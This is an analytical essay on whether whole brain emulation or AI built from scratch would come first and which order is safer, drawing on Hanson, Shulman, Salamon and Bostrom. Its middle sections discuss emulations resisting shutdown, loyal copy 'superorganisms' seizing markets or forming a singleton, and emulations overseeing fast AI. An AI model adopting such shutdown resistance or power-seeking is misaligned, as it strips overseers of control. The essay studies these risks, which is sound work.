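# Whole brain emulation or AI built from scratch: Shulman and Salamon's analyses and the later change of view

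## The two routes and why they were compared

Whole brain emulation, also called uploading, is a proposed way to make a thinking machine by copying a human brain. Technicians would scan one person's brain in very fine detail, build a software model from the scan and run it on a computer. The running copy, called an emulation, should behave much as that person would. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. The main alternative is de novo AI, artificial intelligence that people design from scratch without copying any particular brain. Either route might lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Between 2008 and 2012, Carl Shulman and Anna Salamon, two researchers who worried about what such AI might do, asked which route would reach AGI first and which order would be safer.

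A firm might want software as good as its best contract lawyer. With the de novo approach, programmers devise algorithms that learn contract law from texts and practice, without copying anything from the lawyer's brain. With emulation, technicians scan the lawyer's brain, and the resulting software remembers the firm's clients and drafts in the lawyer's style, even if nobody involved can explain how the lawyer reasons. Neuromorphic AI falls in between. Neuroscientists work out some of the general methods brains use to learn, and engineers build those methods into a new system. It may learn law somewhat as the lawyer did, but it has none of the lawyer's memories and may not have the lawyer's scruples.

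Eth (2017) points out in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* that neuromorphic AI requires a better understanding of the brain's principles, while emulation requires a better understanding of its details. Emulation presumably also needs more computing power, because it has to include many details that a designer could leave out. Some projects would fall somewhere between the two routes, such as a simulation of a generic human brain rather than a particular person's. Machine learning usually counts as de novo AI, although its artificial neural networks are distantly related to brain models.

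Neuromorphic AI had the worst reputation for safety. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, explained part of the reason with an exam analogy in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (2014). A student who works out the answers probably understands more than one who copies a classmate's, and builders who borrow from the brain can likewise succeed without fully understanding what they have built. An emulation's builders may understand just as little, but they at least copy a whole person, including that person's values. LessWrong's wiki entry *Neuromorphic AI* says that such a system lacks both the faithful copy of human values that an emulation might carry and the theoretical guarantees that a cleaner design might allow.

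### Hanson's starting point

The discussion goes back to Robin Hanson's essay *If Uploads Come First* (1994). Hanson supposed that designing intelligence is among the hardest tasks people will ever face. This was his impression from nine years in AI research, and he admitted that many colleagues disagreed. If Hanson was right, computers may match the brain's raw power well before anyone knows how to program them with human-level intelligence. Meanwhile, neuroscientists might reach the much more modest goal of learning how each small unit of the brain (a synapse, a cell, a cluster of cells) changes state in response to its neighbours. They could then take a brain apart, record every unit and connection, and run the whole thing as software.

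Hanson compared whole brain emulation to porting a program, or moving it to a new kind of machine. A programmer who knows the language can port a program without understanding what it does. De novo AI is more like rewriting the program from scratch. Hanson argued that a good enough model of the brain's units should exist because ordinary physics and biochemistry are local and finite, and because brain states survive small disturbances, though finding the model might still be hard.

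Most of the essay is about what follows, and nearly all of it follows from cheap copying. Imagine an uploaded contract lawyer who will agree to a copy whenever the copy could earn enough to find life worth living. Investors lend the price of the hardware, the copy repays them out of wages, and the lawyer keeps agreeing until wages have dropped to that minimum. A few such people are enough to drag wages in the whole trade down to about the lowest that any one of them will accept, and a large share of all contract lawyers are then copies of one person. Over many rounds of copying, selection favours those who value life even when it is hard or short. Total wealth rises all the same, so people who own shares and land could come out ahead while people who live on wages lose. (What loyalty among the copies might do to such a society later became Shulman's subject.)

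Hanson wanted to speed up uploading for reasons of fairness and social peace. If politics delays it while computers keep getting cheaper, the first uploads will arrive when machines can already copy them by the billion and run them very fast, and latecomers will find the jobs taken. Delay would therefore make the change both more unequal and more sudden. The essay treats AI mainly as what eventually ends the upload era, and does not discuss whether emulations would make the later transition to AI safer.

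### What an emulation would take

Hanson had assumed the technology would exist. At a workshop in Oxford on 26 and 27 May 2007, FHI tried to specify what it would consist of. *Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap* (Oxford Martin School, 2007) lists experts in computational neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and neurobiology as participants, and Hanson also attended. The resulting report, *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), became the standard technical reference.

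"Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap" begins by separating emulation from simulation. A brain has a state x(t) at time t, receives inputs I and produces outputs O(t). Its state changes by some rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its outputs depend on its state, O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system simulates the brain if, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, it produces nearly the same outputs. It emulates the brain only if its state also changes by f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states, so its inner workings have to match as well as its behaviour. No model of a brain is likely to meet this standard exactly. Even three neurons can behave chaotically, so the smallest error at the start grows until the model and the brain behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker test, in which the model's errors stay below the brain's own noise and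 the emulation does something the original might well have done.

The work has three stages, the first of which is scanning. The most practical scanning methods destroy the brain. Technicians fix it chemically or freeze it, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. The thinnest nerve fibres measure about 50 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) or less, so the images must show details of around 5 nanometres. The workshop's consensus was a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres, where 50 is the thickness of a slice. At that resolution, the slice-and-image microscopes of 2008 would have needed about 2,000 years to scan 10 cubic millimetres of tissue. A human brain contains about 1.1 × 10²¹ blocks of that size, 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres each. Sandberg and Bostrom tentatively proposed using a thousand slicing machines, each ten times faster than an existing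 prototype, to cut up the brain in three and a half years. A thousand microscopes with a thousand beams each would then image the tenth of the tissue that needs full resolution in just under four more years.

Translation turns the pictures into a model. Software lines up the slices, follows each fibre from one to the next, finds the synapses, sorts the cells into types and estimates the numbers that govern how each part behaves. Estimating these numbers is the weak point, because an electron microscope shows shape much better than chemistry, and it was unclear how well researchers could infer a synapse's strength from its shape. For example, biologists had published the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*'s 302 neurons in 1986, but in 2008 they still lacked detailed measurements of the neurons' electrical behaviour.

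The third stage, running the model, requires memory, processing power and fast links between processors. It also requires a simulated or robotic body, since people cut off from sensation begin to show mental deficits within days. Simulating the body and its surroundings takes little computing power compared with simulating the brain. The computing power needed for the brain depends on how much detail the model must include, and Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish eleven levels of detail. The figures are rough orders of magnitude for one human brain running at normal speed.

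| Level | What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High-level modules of thought, as in classic AI | no estimate | no estimate |
| 2 | Connections between brain regions | 0.00003 | no estimate |
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ |
| 4 | The firing of single neurons and the state of their synapses | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ |
| 5 | Also ion channels, currents and voltages within each cell | 10,000 | 10²² |
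| 6 | Also concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | 10⁶ | 10²⁵ |
| 7 | Also proteins and gene expression | 10⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| 8 | Also the states of protein complexes | 10⁸ | 10²⁷ |
| 9 | Also where in the cell those complexes lie | 10⁹ | 10³⁰ |
| 10 | Single molecules | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ |
| 11 | Quantum interactions | no estimate | no estimate |

The figures in the last column come from multiplying three inputs. At level 6 there are about 10¹⁸ quantities to track, and each needs 1,000 operations per step at 10,000 steps a second, which makes 10²⁵ operations a second. (The inputs for level 4 multiply to 10¹⁹, ten times the printed figure.) The fastest supercomputer of June 2008 could perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second.

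In an informal poll, most workshop participants thought emulation would need the detail of levels 4 to 6, and the scanning resolution above is meant for all three levels. Two participants hoped that coarser models would be enough. Two others thought the first emulations might need level 8 or 9, even if later ones could work with much less detail. John Fiala, whose hierarchy the table adapts, thought that capturing an individual would take at least level 4, and that capturing everything a brain computes would probably take level 6 or finer.

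Whole brain emulation assumes what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that at some level between atoms and the whole brain, the larger parts follow their own rules and the finer detail stops mattering. Computers have such a level, which is why one machine can imitate another without modelling its electric currents, but turbulent fluids do not. If brains are like turbulent fluids in this respect, emulation will fail, and in 2008 nobody could rule that out.

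### A known target and a missing insight

Even so, emulation looked more predictable than AI built from scratch. Its goal was clear, and planners could list what it required and track progress on each part. Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation at the level of neurons and synapses would require somewhat sharper microscopes, much more automation, a research push on inferring function from images, and otherwise ordinary progress in neuroscience and computer hardware. Emulations of a worm, an insect and a mouse would mark progress along the way, and trends in hardware prices allowed rough forecasts of dates. In 2014, Bostrom still said in The Conversation that emulation needed very sophisticated technology but "no new deep theoretical breakthrough".

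Nobody knew which insights were still needed to build AI from scratch, or how many, so nobody could say how close it was. Sandberg and Bostrom contrast it with emulation on this point, observing that AI lacks any clear measure of the distance to success.

The contrast is fair for microscopes and computers, which improve with money and effort. It is weaker for translation, where the open question was scientific, and the roadmap acknowledges that funding is less effective at closing gaps in neuroscience. Level 6 would also need ten million times as much computing power as level 4, which is a lot of uncertainty for an engineering task. Eth later argued that modellers would have to study what happens inside synapses in living tissue on a large scale, which would require nanoscale probes as well as better slicing.

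Not knowing what was missing from AI built from scratch told forecasters very little about when someone would find it. Such AI could have been a century off or quite close, and Hanson's premise that it is very hard was a guess about something nobody could measure. The claim that emulation would come first therefore needed its own evidence, beyond the claim that emulation was more predictable.

### The institutes and their questions

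Shulman and Salamon studied the question at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a small research organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). SIAI worked closely with FHI and aimed to create what it called Friendly AI, very capable AI whose goals are reliably good for people. Salamon had recently joined its research staff when she spoke at its 2009 Singularity Summit. In her talk, *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, she argued that AI able to improve AI might change the world very suddenly, and that almost any goals it had would be fatal to humanity unless its designers had chosen them with great care. By then Shulman had written about emulations in the debate between Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky and colleagues over how abruptly such AI would arrive. Yudkowsky, Hanson's main opponent, was SIAI's best-known researcher.

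Emulation appealed to people with these worries because an emulation would start out with human values and a human psychology, whereas a designed mind might have nearly any goals. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon called emulations "a relatively known quantity" but warned that they would not be the final stage. If human researchers can design AGI, emulated researchers can design it faster. De novo AI would therefore probably come in either case, and whether emulation came first would determine who built it and under what conditions. Salamon's *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* reports that most participants in a 2009 workshop poll thought emulation would be a safer route.

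This literature covers three questions that are easily confused: which technology will come first if nobody interferes, which order would be safer, and whether anyone should try to change the order. Someone can believe that emulations would be safer but will arrive decades after AI built from scratch. Someone who thinks they would be safer and could come first can still oppose a push for them, because it might help a competing technology more. Salamon was least sure about this last point. Better hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience all bring emulation nearer, but each also speeds up brain-like AI.

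## What copying would do to a society of emulations

On 22 November 2008, Hanson described how the first emulations might come to market. Once a project with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups would try. The first working emulation might cost too much to run to be very useful, so its makers would concentrate on making it cheaper. Somebody would start selling emulations once they cost clearly less than the people they could replace. Hanson expected the closest rivals to be little more than a year behind. He thought the leading country might dominate the world as much as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution, but he did not expect it to take over. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the post and the argument it started.

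Shulman replied the same day in the Overcoming Bias post *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*. He pointed out that once emulations can do skilled work for less than a human wage, the project can put them to work on its own research. An emulated engineer can study an unfamiliar field at high speed, and the project can then run many copies of the trained engineer. Progress then depends on how much hardware the project has, because the project no longer has to find and train experts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5,000 engineers built the first emulation and a government then provides enough machines for 5 million copies of the best of them. If the work divided perfectly, the copies would do a year of the old team's work in about nine hours. Some steps would have to wait for others, but even a hundredth of that speed-up would turn a year into five weeks.

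Shulman also sketched a small model. Let s be the researcher-years that have gone into improving the emulation software, h the project's hardware, and e the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then

ds/dt = h · e(s)

and e rises with s, because better software fits more researchers onto the same machine. If e rises in proportion to s, so that e = cs, the stock of research doubles every (ln 2)/(hc) years. If e rises as a lower power of s, each doubling takes longer than the one before. If it rises as a higher power, each doubling is quicker and progress explodes.

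Under the equation, ten times as much hardware makes the same course of progress run ten times faster, but a project with steeply diminishing returns still slows down eventually. This does not quite support Shulman's view that the extra hardware could turn steady doubling into an immediate explosion. However, a decade of progress in one year might be enough for Shulman's purposes, since rivals would have only that year to catch up.

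The project would still need the hardware. A government could hand over much of its country's server capacity, and Shulman expected governments to seize any private project they discovered. A firm that stayed hidden could sell books, music and games made by fast emulations without revealing who made them, or approach a few dozen billionaires and executives with server farms.

Hanson objected that Shulman had overlooked opportunity cost. If an emulation could earn $100 an hour working for someone else, an hour of in-house research costs its owner $100 in lost revenue, however cheap the emulation is to run. On this view, making emulations gives a firm wealth but no research advantage over other wealthy firms. Shulman answered that selling the technology would reveal its secrets, so even a firm that cared only about profit should improve its emulations in private first. Both arguments are economically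 sound, but much of the dispute depends on how long a leader could keep its methods secret, and neither had much evidence on that. Hanson expected leaks, while Shulman noted that companies and armies often keep technical secrets for months or more.

### The Alices and the Bobs

In his next post, a day later, Shulman accepted Hanson's picture of a competitive market and asked whether it would be stable. In his example, millions of copies of a programmer called Alice live on a Google server farm and specialise in one programming language. A new language replaces it, and copies of Bob, who know the new language, offer to do the work more cheaply. The Alices can no longer pay for their hardware, and Google is about to switch them off. They may well resist, and they can look for allies among the many other emulations who expect to be switched off soon.

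Shulman argued that this leaves Hanson with a dilemma. If emulations resist eviction, they will probably seize the investors' property, and humans will lose the investments they were supposed to live on. If emulations are obedient enough to accept eviction again and again, a government could use equally obedient emulations to take control of the world.

Hanson replied that ordinary people in poor societies have accepted slavery, starvation and vast inequality, mostly without totalitarian rule. He also suggested practical ways to prevent revolts. Firms could release new versions gradually, keep copies with the same skills on scattered machines, and train each family of copies for several trades so that no single change ruins all of them. Other copies of Alice could own the hardware and switch copies off. Lenders might also have to promise retirement in a cheap, slow virtual world. Shulman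 agreed that such methods could work, but took this as evidence for his view that Hanson's world depends on powerful means of control.

Hanson has the stronger argument about ordinary evictions. An emulation that accepts retirement under a contract might not be willing to fight for a dictator, and Shulman treats these two kinds of obedience as the same. His dilemma is more convincing when applied to the police, who would have to enforce millions of evictions while facing eviction themselves.

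### How a superorganism would work

In these exchanges Shulman had already suggested that a government could copy a few loyal people, test the copies and regularly restore them from old files. He generalised the idea in January 2010 in an Oxford seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, which covered any intelligent software that could be copied. The paper he wrote that year, *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, concentrates on emulations. It argues that competition would favour superorganisms, by which Shulman means groups of related emulations who are each ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

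The simplest advantage of copying is that a firm can save a worker at their best. People work much worse when they are tired, distracted or bored, and not at all while asleep. A firm with an emulated contract lawyer can save the lawyer's state on a good morning, start a copy from that state whenever a short job comes in, and delete the copy when the job is done. For a longer job, the firm can also save the lawyer's state after the lawyer has read the case file, then start several copies from it that each draft one part of the contract. Shulman guessed that this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. It would also mean deleting enormous numbers of emulations, many of whom might want to keep living.

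Experiments could bring larger gains, because their results accumulate. A superorganism could teach a million copies of one person in different ways, test them all, keep the best and start the next round from those. It could also alter the emulation software to imitate drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Most such changes would probably leave the copy impaired or mentally ill, so the method depends on being able to delete the failures. Some discoveries would work only on the person experimented on, giving that person's copies an advantage that others could not easily imitate.

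A superorganism could apply the same methods to loyalty. It could put copies through psychological tests and staged temptations, inspect their software directly, and choose a saved state whose motives it trusted. Copies would start with the same values, but different experiences might make those values drift apart. To prevent that, each copy would work for a limited time and then agree to be deleted, and a fresh copy of the same saved state would replace it. Any number of workers could then trust one another without courts or contracts. They could also keep their wages up by agreeing to limit their own numbers, whereas the makers of an ordinary enhanced emulation would have to sue anyone who pirated it.

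### Why someone might agree to deletion

All of this requires people who will accept deletion, and Shulman thought some already would. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, such as the continuation of memories and intentions, rather than identity itself. On a view like this, losing a copy made last night may be no worse than forgetting an evening at a party. Other people might regard deletion as death and accept it anyway, as a soldier accepts the risk of dying for a country. Even someone who cared only about their own future copies would have a reason to encourage this attitude. If Alice is about to split into two people and cares equally about both, she will want them to care equally about each other.

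Shulman cited the 2009 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, which included a question about a teletransporter that destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Preposterous Universe's *Who Are You?* reports that of 931 philosophers, 337 accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives and 290 towards the view that the person dies. In the broader 2020 survey, 35% chose survival and 40% chose death, according to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*. That survey also included a question about replacing a brain with a digital emulation, for which 27% chose survival and 54% chose death.

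The teletransporter is an imperfect test of whether people would accept deletion, as Shulman acknowledged. The traveller has a successor who remembers everything up to the journey, whereas a copy facing deletion leaves behind only siblings who lack its latest memories. A philosopher who would step into the machine might still object to being deleted. But the argument doesn't require most people to accept deletion, because employers could choose whom to copy, and copies of a few willing people could make up a whole workforce. Those copies would have to remain willing when their own turn came, and a questionnaire is weak evidence that they would.

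### How a small advantage could take over a market

Hanson had already argued that copying would push wages down to the cost of staying alive, which for an emulation mostly means renting hardware. Shulman added that in such a market even a modest advantage could be decisive. The following numbers are invented. An ordinary emulation checks 10 contracts an hour at 10 cents each and earns $1.00. Hardware rents for 60 cents an hour, so investors make more copies until competition for machines has raised the rent to $1.00. (Pay per contract would fall as well, but leave that aside for a moment.)

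Suppose a superorganism enters the market and its members each check 11 contracts an hour. Each member earns $1.10, which is more than the $1.00 rent on its hardware, so the members make more copies of themselves. Suppose the extra work lowers the price of a check to just over 9 cents while the rent stays the same. The superorganism's members then break even, but an ordinary emulation earns only 91 cents and cannot pay for its hardware. A 10% advantage has given the superorganism the whole market, apart from emulations with savings or other income to live on.

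A country could ban superorganisms, but Shulman thought international competition would put pressure on the ban. If economies of emulations doubled every few weeks, a country that allowed superorganisms could soon be far richer and better armed than one that did not. Other countries would then have to adopt its rules or risk having them imposed.

### War, inspectors and the singleton

Shulman illustrates the military side with two powers that both have weapons of mass destruction. Whoever strikes first destroys the other completely, but retaliation kills 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. Each inhabitant therefore faces a 90% chance of death, which makes the attack a disaster for them if they care about their own lives. But a superorganism can treat the deaths much like its everyday deletions and replace the dead members as it builds new hardware with captured resources.

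This weakens deterrence, although the example assumes that the attacker's saved files survive and that something worth capturing remains after the other side is completely destroyed. A retaliatory strike on the files and factories would threaten what a superorganism does care about.

The same qualities could help keep the peace. Two countries that distrust each other might want to ban a dangerous technology but be unable to check that the other is complying. In Shulman's scheme, they send out joint teams of inspectors containing copies from both sides. The inspectors run inside open-source software that protects them from tampering, and both governments can see everything the inspectors see. Each inspector has an independent way to raise the alarm. Messages are short and public, which makes it hard to hide a code in them. Regular resets to a saved state erase any secrets the inspectors have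 learned, so a country can let them in without revealing its defences to its rival.

If enough countries joined, the result would be a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. It could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or even a moral code that everyone enforces on everyone else. A singleton could stop arms races and other contests that no participant can safely leave. But if it went bad, there would be no rival state to overtake it and nowhere to emigrate to, and good enough surveillance might make it permanent.

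On Shulman's argument, superorganisms would make it easier for a group with bad values to take control, because copies of one trusted emulation could staff an entire army, police force and civil service. There might be one such copy for every other resident, enough to protect a liberal constitution or make a tyranny permanent.

They also make it easier to stop ruinous competition, in which a group that refuses a profitable but risky change to its own minds may be unable to afford its hardware. Many such changes might leave emulations without most of what people value, including happiness or even consciousness. Competing space colonists might also use nearly all the resources they found to spread faster. Shulman thought emulations would probably try to form a singleton to prevent this, but that competition might already have made their values quite inhuman by the time they succeeded.

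He advised starting early by carefully choosing the first people to emulate, testing them and encouraging benevolent traits. If those emulations later formed superorganisms and then a singleton, more of what humans value might survive. The first choice is especially important because the resets would preserve any flaws the tests had missed, as well as virtues.

### Hanson's objections

Hanson took up the paper in October 2011, in the Overcoming Bias post *Shulman On Superorgs*. He began with the general claim that evolution favours large groups with shared values. He observed that, in nature and in human institutions, values agree much more closely on a small scale than on a large one. The parts of a single brain agree more than the members of a species do, and a firm's staff agree more than a nation's citizens. To Hanson, Shulman seemed to assume that a mind's values sit in something like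 a small separate file that it can easily copy. In a large mind, values may be mixed up with everything else and change as each part adapts to its own work, so finding and removing the differences could take a lot of work. Shared values also do not guarantee good coordination. If emulations did gain from sharing values more widely, Hanson thought this would justify somewhat larger groups, but not one that covered the world.

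His second objection was to the resets. Copies that do different jobs learn different things, and there may be no way to merge these lessons into one mind. A superorganism that always returns to one master copy would lose most of them and innovate less. The copy that is best on average may also be worse at each job than that job's specialist. In the invented example, the superorganism that checks 11 contracts an hour might write only 9 pages of software while its competitors write 10, so it would win the market for checking contracts and lose the one for software.

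This seriously weakens the idea that one superorganism would take over the whole economy, but it does less to weaken the idea that superorganisms would be common. Shulman required only that a superorganism's members be related, and he allowed new saved states after training, so it could keep one file for its lawyers and another for its programmers. But more training means more varied experience, which causes values to drift apart. A superorganism would have to give up some skill to keep its members loyal, and nobody knows how much.

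Hanson also doubted that emulations could become more loyal without losing something else, writing that he saw "no coordinate-by-values free lunch." Biological and cultural evolution have long fitted human minds for loyal teams, so pushing them further might weaken something else, such as mental agility. He thought most of the gains Shulman described were available through property rights, contracts and trade. Before copying itself, an emulation can agree that the copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer support itself. People who accept such terms calmly would have some advantage, but they would not need to be devoted to a group. Emulations would need property rights in any case, to stop strangers from robbing or enslaving them, and applying the same rights among copies of one person would add little expense.

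Hanson and Shulman partly agree about how emulations would work. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of Hanson's later book *The Age of Em*, describes short-lived copies called spurs that may run for a couple of hours, finish a task and end. Hanson also expected employers to copy workers at their most productive. In a note added to his reply to Shulman, he accepted that copies of one intensely trained emulation would do a range of jobs and would coordinate somewhat better because they shared values. He saw no reason for this to extend much further. In a separate Overcoming Bias post, he compared families of copies to the clans that industrial societies had to weaken so that people could change jobs and work fairly with strangers. Firms and cities of emulations would have similar reasons to guard against favouritism and avoid relying on any one family.

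Shulman's account of reusing workers at their peak is convincing, and contracts could secure much of the benefit without superorganisms. The argument that superorganisms would dominate the market is much weaker. It works only if their advantage extends across many kinds of work and exceeds the cost of keeping them loyal, and Shulman gave no estimate of either.

Hanson's reply is less convincing about governments and war. Contracts need someone to enforce them, and no court can do that between two hostile states. Guards and inspectors may also need less of the specialised learning that resets destroy, while their employers have more to gain from loyalty. A government could therefore find superorganisms useful even if most firms did not. It would still need a large lead over its rivals to form a singleton by force, and that lead would depend on how quickly the methods leaked, a question left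 unsettled in 2008.

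## Would emulations first make later AI safer, and should they be hurried?

Despite these dangers, many people who worried about AI hoped that emulations would come first. Accounts of the informal poll at the workshop after the 2009 Singularity Summit differ slightly on how one-sided it was. Salamon reported that "the vast majority" favoured emulation as the safer route. One participant recalled that almost everyone, including Hanson, Yudkowsky and all the SIAI people, had hoped for emulations first, and that the only exceptions were people building AGI without working on its safety. According to a 2010 account, every attendee hoped for emulations, mainly because they feared a sudden explosion in AI's abilities and not because they were optimistic about emulation. Most of these people already took the danger from AI seriously, so their agreement is weak evidence that they were right.

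### How emulations might help

Salamon and Shulman set out their reasons in the talk on emulation as a platform for safe AGI, and Salamon summarised them in an abstract for AGI-11, a 2011 research conference. They started from the idea that the present state of the world will eventually give way to something more permanent: human extinction, totalitarian rule, or an intelligence explosion (a rapid cycle in which AI improves AI) that people may or may not control. A world with emulations would also be temporary, because emulated researchers could build AGI. Salamon thought that passing through such a world would probably improve the chance of a good outcome.

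One reason is that people already know a lot about human psychology. A government could decide years in advance whom to copy, and design rules that give the copies good reasons to behave well. It is much harder to write such rules for an AI built from scratch before anyone knows how it will work. A race to build emulations might also do less damage than a race to build AI from scratch. A hurried AI developer can skip safety work and still build a powerful system, whereas an emulation that works at all should resemble the person it copies. Salamon added that emulations might take a longer view than other people, since they could live indefinitely and would already have seen one radical technological change.

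Bostrom was less sure that an emulation would resemble the original. In The Conversation, he predicted that a cruder technology would come before faithful emulation and produce a "distorted human-ish mind". *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), adds that copying someone's values may require a more exact emulation than copying their economic skills. An emulated contract lawyer might draft excellent contracts without the original's scruples, and firms might still buy it. Even a perfect copy would have human faults, and nobody knows how emulations would behave after substantial modification.

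Emulations could also supervise AI that is too fast for ordinary people to follow. If an AI spends an hour on something suspicious, a human supervisor has an hour to notice, while an emulation running a thousand times faster has the equivalent of six weeks. A team of copies can also divide up the work.

Speed would also change how researchers build AI. If a program needs a year to find a good design by trial and error, an ordinary researcher might wait, but to a researcher running a thousand times faster the wait would feel like a thousand years. Working out the theory would then look much more attractive, and Salamon thought this would favour deep understanding over brute force. The talk illustrates the point with what Yudkowsky jokingly called Moore's Law of Mad Science, which holds that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Emulations would speed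 up along with their computers, so from their point of view the computers would never get faster. However, a project with human staff could still use the same computers for brute force.

The talk gives an example based on the nuclear bomb, which the United States built about four years before any other country. If an emulation project had a similar lead over a rival and could run its researchers a thousand times faster than a human brain, they would have 4,000 subjective years to work on safety. At a hundred times human speed, they would have 400.

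Salamon made this conditional on having a lot of hardware. By the roadmap's estimates for level 4, running one emulated researcher at that speed would take about 10²¹ operations a second, a million times what the fastest supercomputer of 2008 could do.

### If rivals speed up too

Critics objected that emulated researchers could work for any project, including one that ignored safety. If every project can do a thousand years of research in one year, the careless ones may still finish first, just at an earlier date.

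Defenders of the emulation route replied that safe AI is probably much harder to build than unsafe AI. Without emulations, safety researchers would need a large advantage and might have only 50 to 80 years to use it, while with emulations a small lead could be enough. A group that dominated emulation would already have most of the power that AI could offer, so it would have no urgent reason to build AI and could spend subjective centuries deciding what to do. If its emulations formed a singleton, they could also hold back dangerous AI projects elsewhere. The critics answered that people often act recklessly without a strong reason. They thought safety researchers should develop enough theory beforehand to make a deliberate delay respectable.

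The defenders' reply is reasonable only if one project has a clear lead. At Salamon's higher speed, even the lead of about a year that Hanson expected would give the leader's emulations a thousand years of subjective time, but they might have to spend much of it staying ahead. If several projects got fast emulations at about the same time, the extra years would mostly give none of them an advantage, since their rivals would have them too. Emulations' familiar psychology and their use as fast supervisors would still help in that case.

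There is also a cost to having two transitions instead of one. The arrival of emulations could itself go badly, and if it went well, people would still have to get through the arrival of AI. Let e be the chance of disaster when emulations arrive, and d the chance of disaster when AI follows. The chance of a good outcome is then

w = (1 − e)(1 − d)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that going straight to AI carries a 50% risk and that having emulations first cuts this to 35%. If the arrival of emulations carries a 15% risk, the chance of getting through both safely is 0.85 × 0.65, or about 55%, compared with 50% for going straight to AI. If it carries a 25% risk, the chance is about 49%, so developing emulations first is slightly worse.

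*Superintelligence 27* lists several reasons Bostrom gave for expecting the second transition to be easier. A new AI would have less of an advantage over emulations, which would already be fast and numerous, and they could probably control it better because their abilities would be closer to its own. The leading emulation project might also have a longer lead in AI and face less interference from rivals. Bostrom concluded that emulation probably reduces the risk of the first transition, but that its overall effect is unclear once the second is included.

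### Why a safer order might not be worth pursuing

In an online discussion in early 2010, Shulman wrote that people at SIAI and FHI agreed it would probably be better to have emulations before AI built from scratch, although further analysis might change their minds. He was much less sure that speeding up emulation was the best use of extra effort.

Part of the doubt was about preparation. The theory behind safe AI might take decades and be impossible to rush, in which case people should start on it early. Or the institutions needed to manage emulations might take decades of political groundwork. Shulman also pointed out that a change people can see coming will attract attention anyway, so unusually far-sighted people may do more good by preparing for one that gives little warning. This seems to favour work on AI safety, since emulated worms, insects and mice would give the public some warning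 of human emulation.

The other doubt was that speeding up emulation could also speed up neuromorphic AI, since the two share much of their research. Differential technological development, which means speeding up safer technologies relative to more dangerous ones, is easiest when the two kinds depend on different research. Salamon thought outsiders could do little about the pace of computer hardware but could help automate brain imaging or fund computational neuroscience, which looked like the bottleneck. Salamon also mentioned another possible order, in which a partly controlled AI helps develop emulations, which then help build more sophisticated AI.

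A project to emulate the contract lawyer may have good models of how neurons change during learning, and maps of small pieces of brain, long before it can copy that person. These would not reproduce the lawyer's memories or character, but they might be enough for engineers to build a new system that learns law in a brain-like way. The project would then have sped up neuromorphic AI, the route people trusted least. In The Conversation, Bostrom predicted that work on emulation would probably have this effect before anyone had managed even a crude emulation.

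Some people with more knowledge of the brain were less worried. Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* reports that Anders Sandberg, co-author of the FHI roadmap, and the neuroscientist Randal Koene concluded that emulation research might not help AI very much. Copying a brain does not necessarily require understanding its algorithms better. Carboncopies promotes emulation research, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but Stuart Armstrong of FHI also noticed that the more neurobiology his colleagues knew, the harder they generally thought it would be to get neuromorphic AI from a partial emulation.

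The risk probably depends on the kind of research. Emulation needs both faster microscopes and good models of how synapses change. The microscopes produce more detailed maps, which may show little about how the brain learns, while the models are much closer to something an AI engineer could use.

### The 2011 workshop

After its 2011 Summit, SIAI returned to the question at a two-day workshop, where most of its researchers and a few others discussed emulation for more than ten hours. According to quotations in an online discussion of the workshop's report, the group estimated a roughly 14% chance of a good outcome if de novo AI came first, whether or not it was Friendly AI. The group's best guess was that humanity should not accelerate emulation technology.

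The group used timing as a tiebreaker against speeding up emulation, because they thought that work on it would, if anything, bring machine superintelligence sooner and leave less time to prepare. Their need for a tiebreaker suggests that the other arguments were fairly evenly balanced. The same reasoning about timing counts against speeding up de novo AI, and SIAI accepted this. SIAI also left open whether some narrower kinds of emulation research might be worth speeding up.

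The verdict was tentative. The report acknowledged many shortcomings in how the workshop had collected judgements, and one reader pointed out that the group seemed to include no academic neuroscientists. That is a serious gap, because the size of the spillover is largely a question about neuroscience.

A simple formula, which is only an illustration, shows how someone could prefer emulations first and still oppose a push for them. Let p be the chance that emulations come first. As before, w is the chance of a good outcome if they do, and a is the chance of a good outcome if AI comes first. The total chance of a good outcome is

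pw + (1 − p)a

The table takes the workshop's 14% as the starting value of a. All the other inputs are invented.

| Case | p | w | a | Total chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pushes for emulation | 10% | 20% | 14% | 14.60% |
| A push makes emulation likelier to come first | 12% | 20% | 14% | 14.72% |
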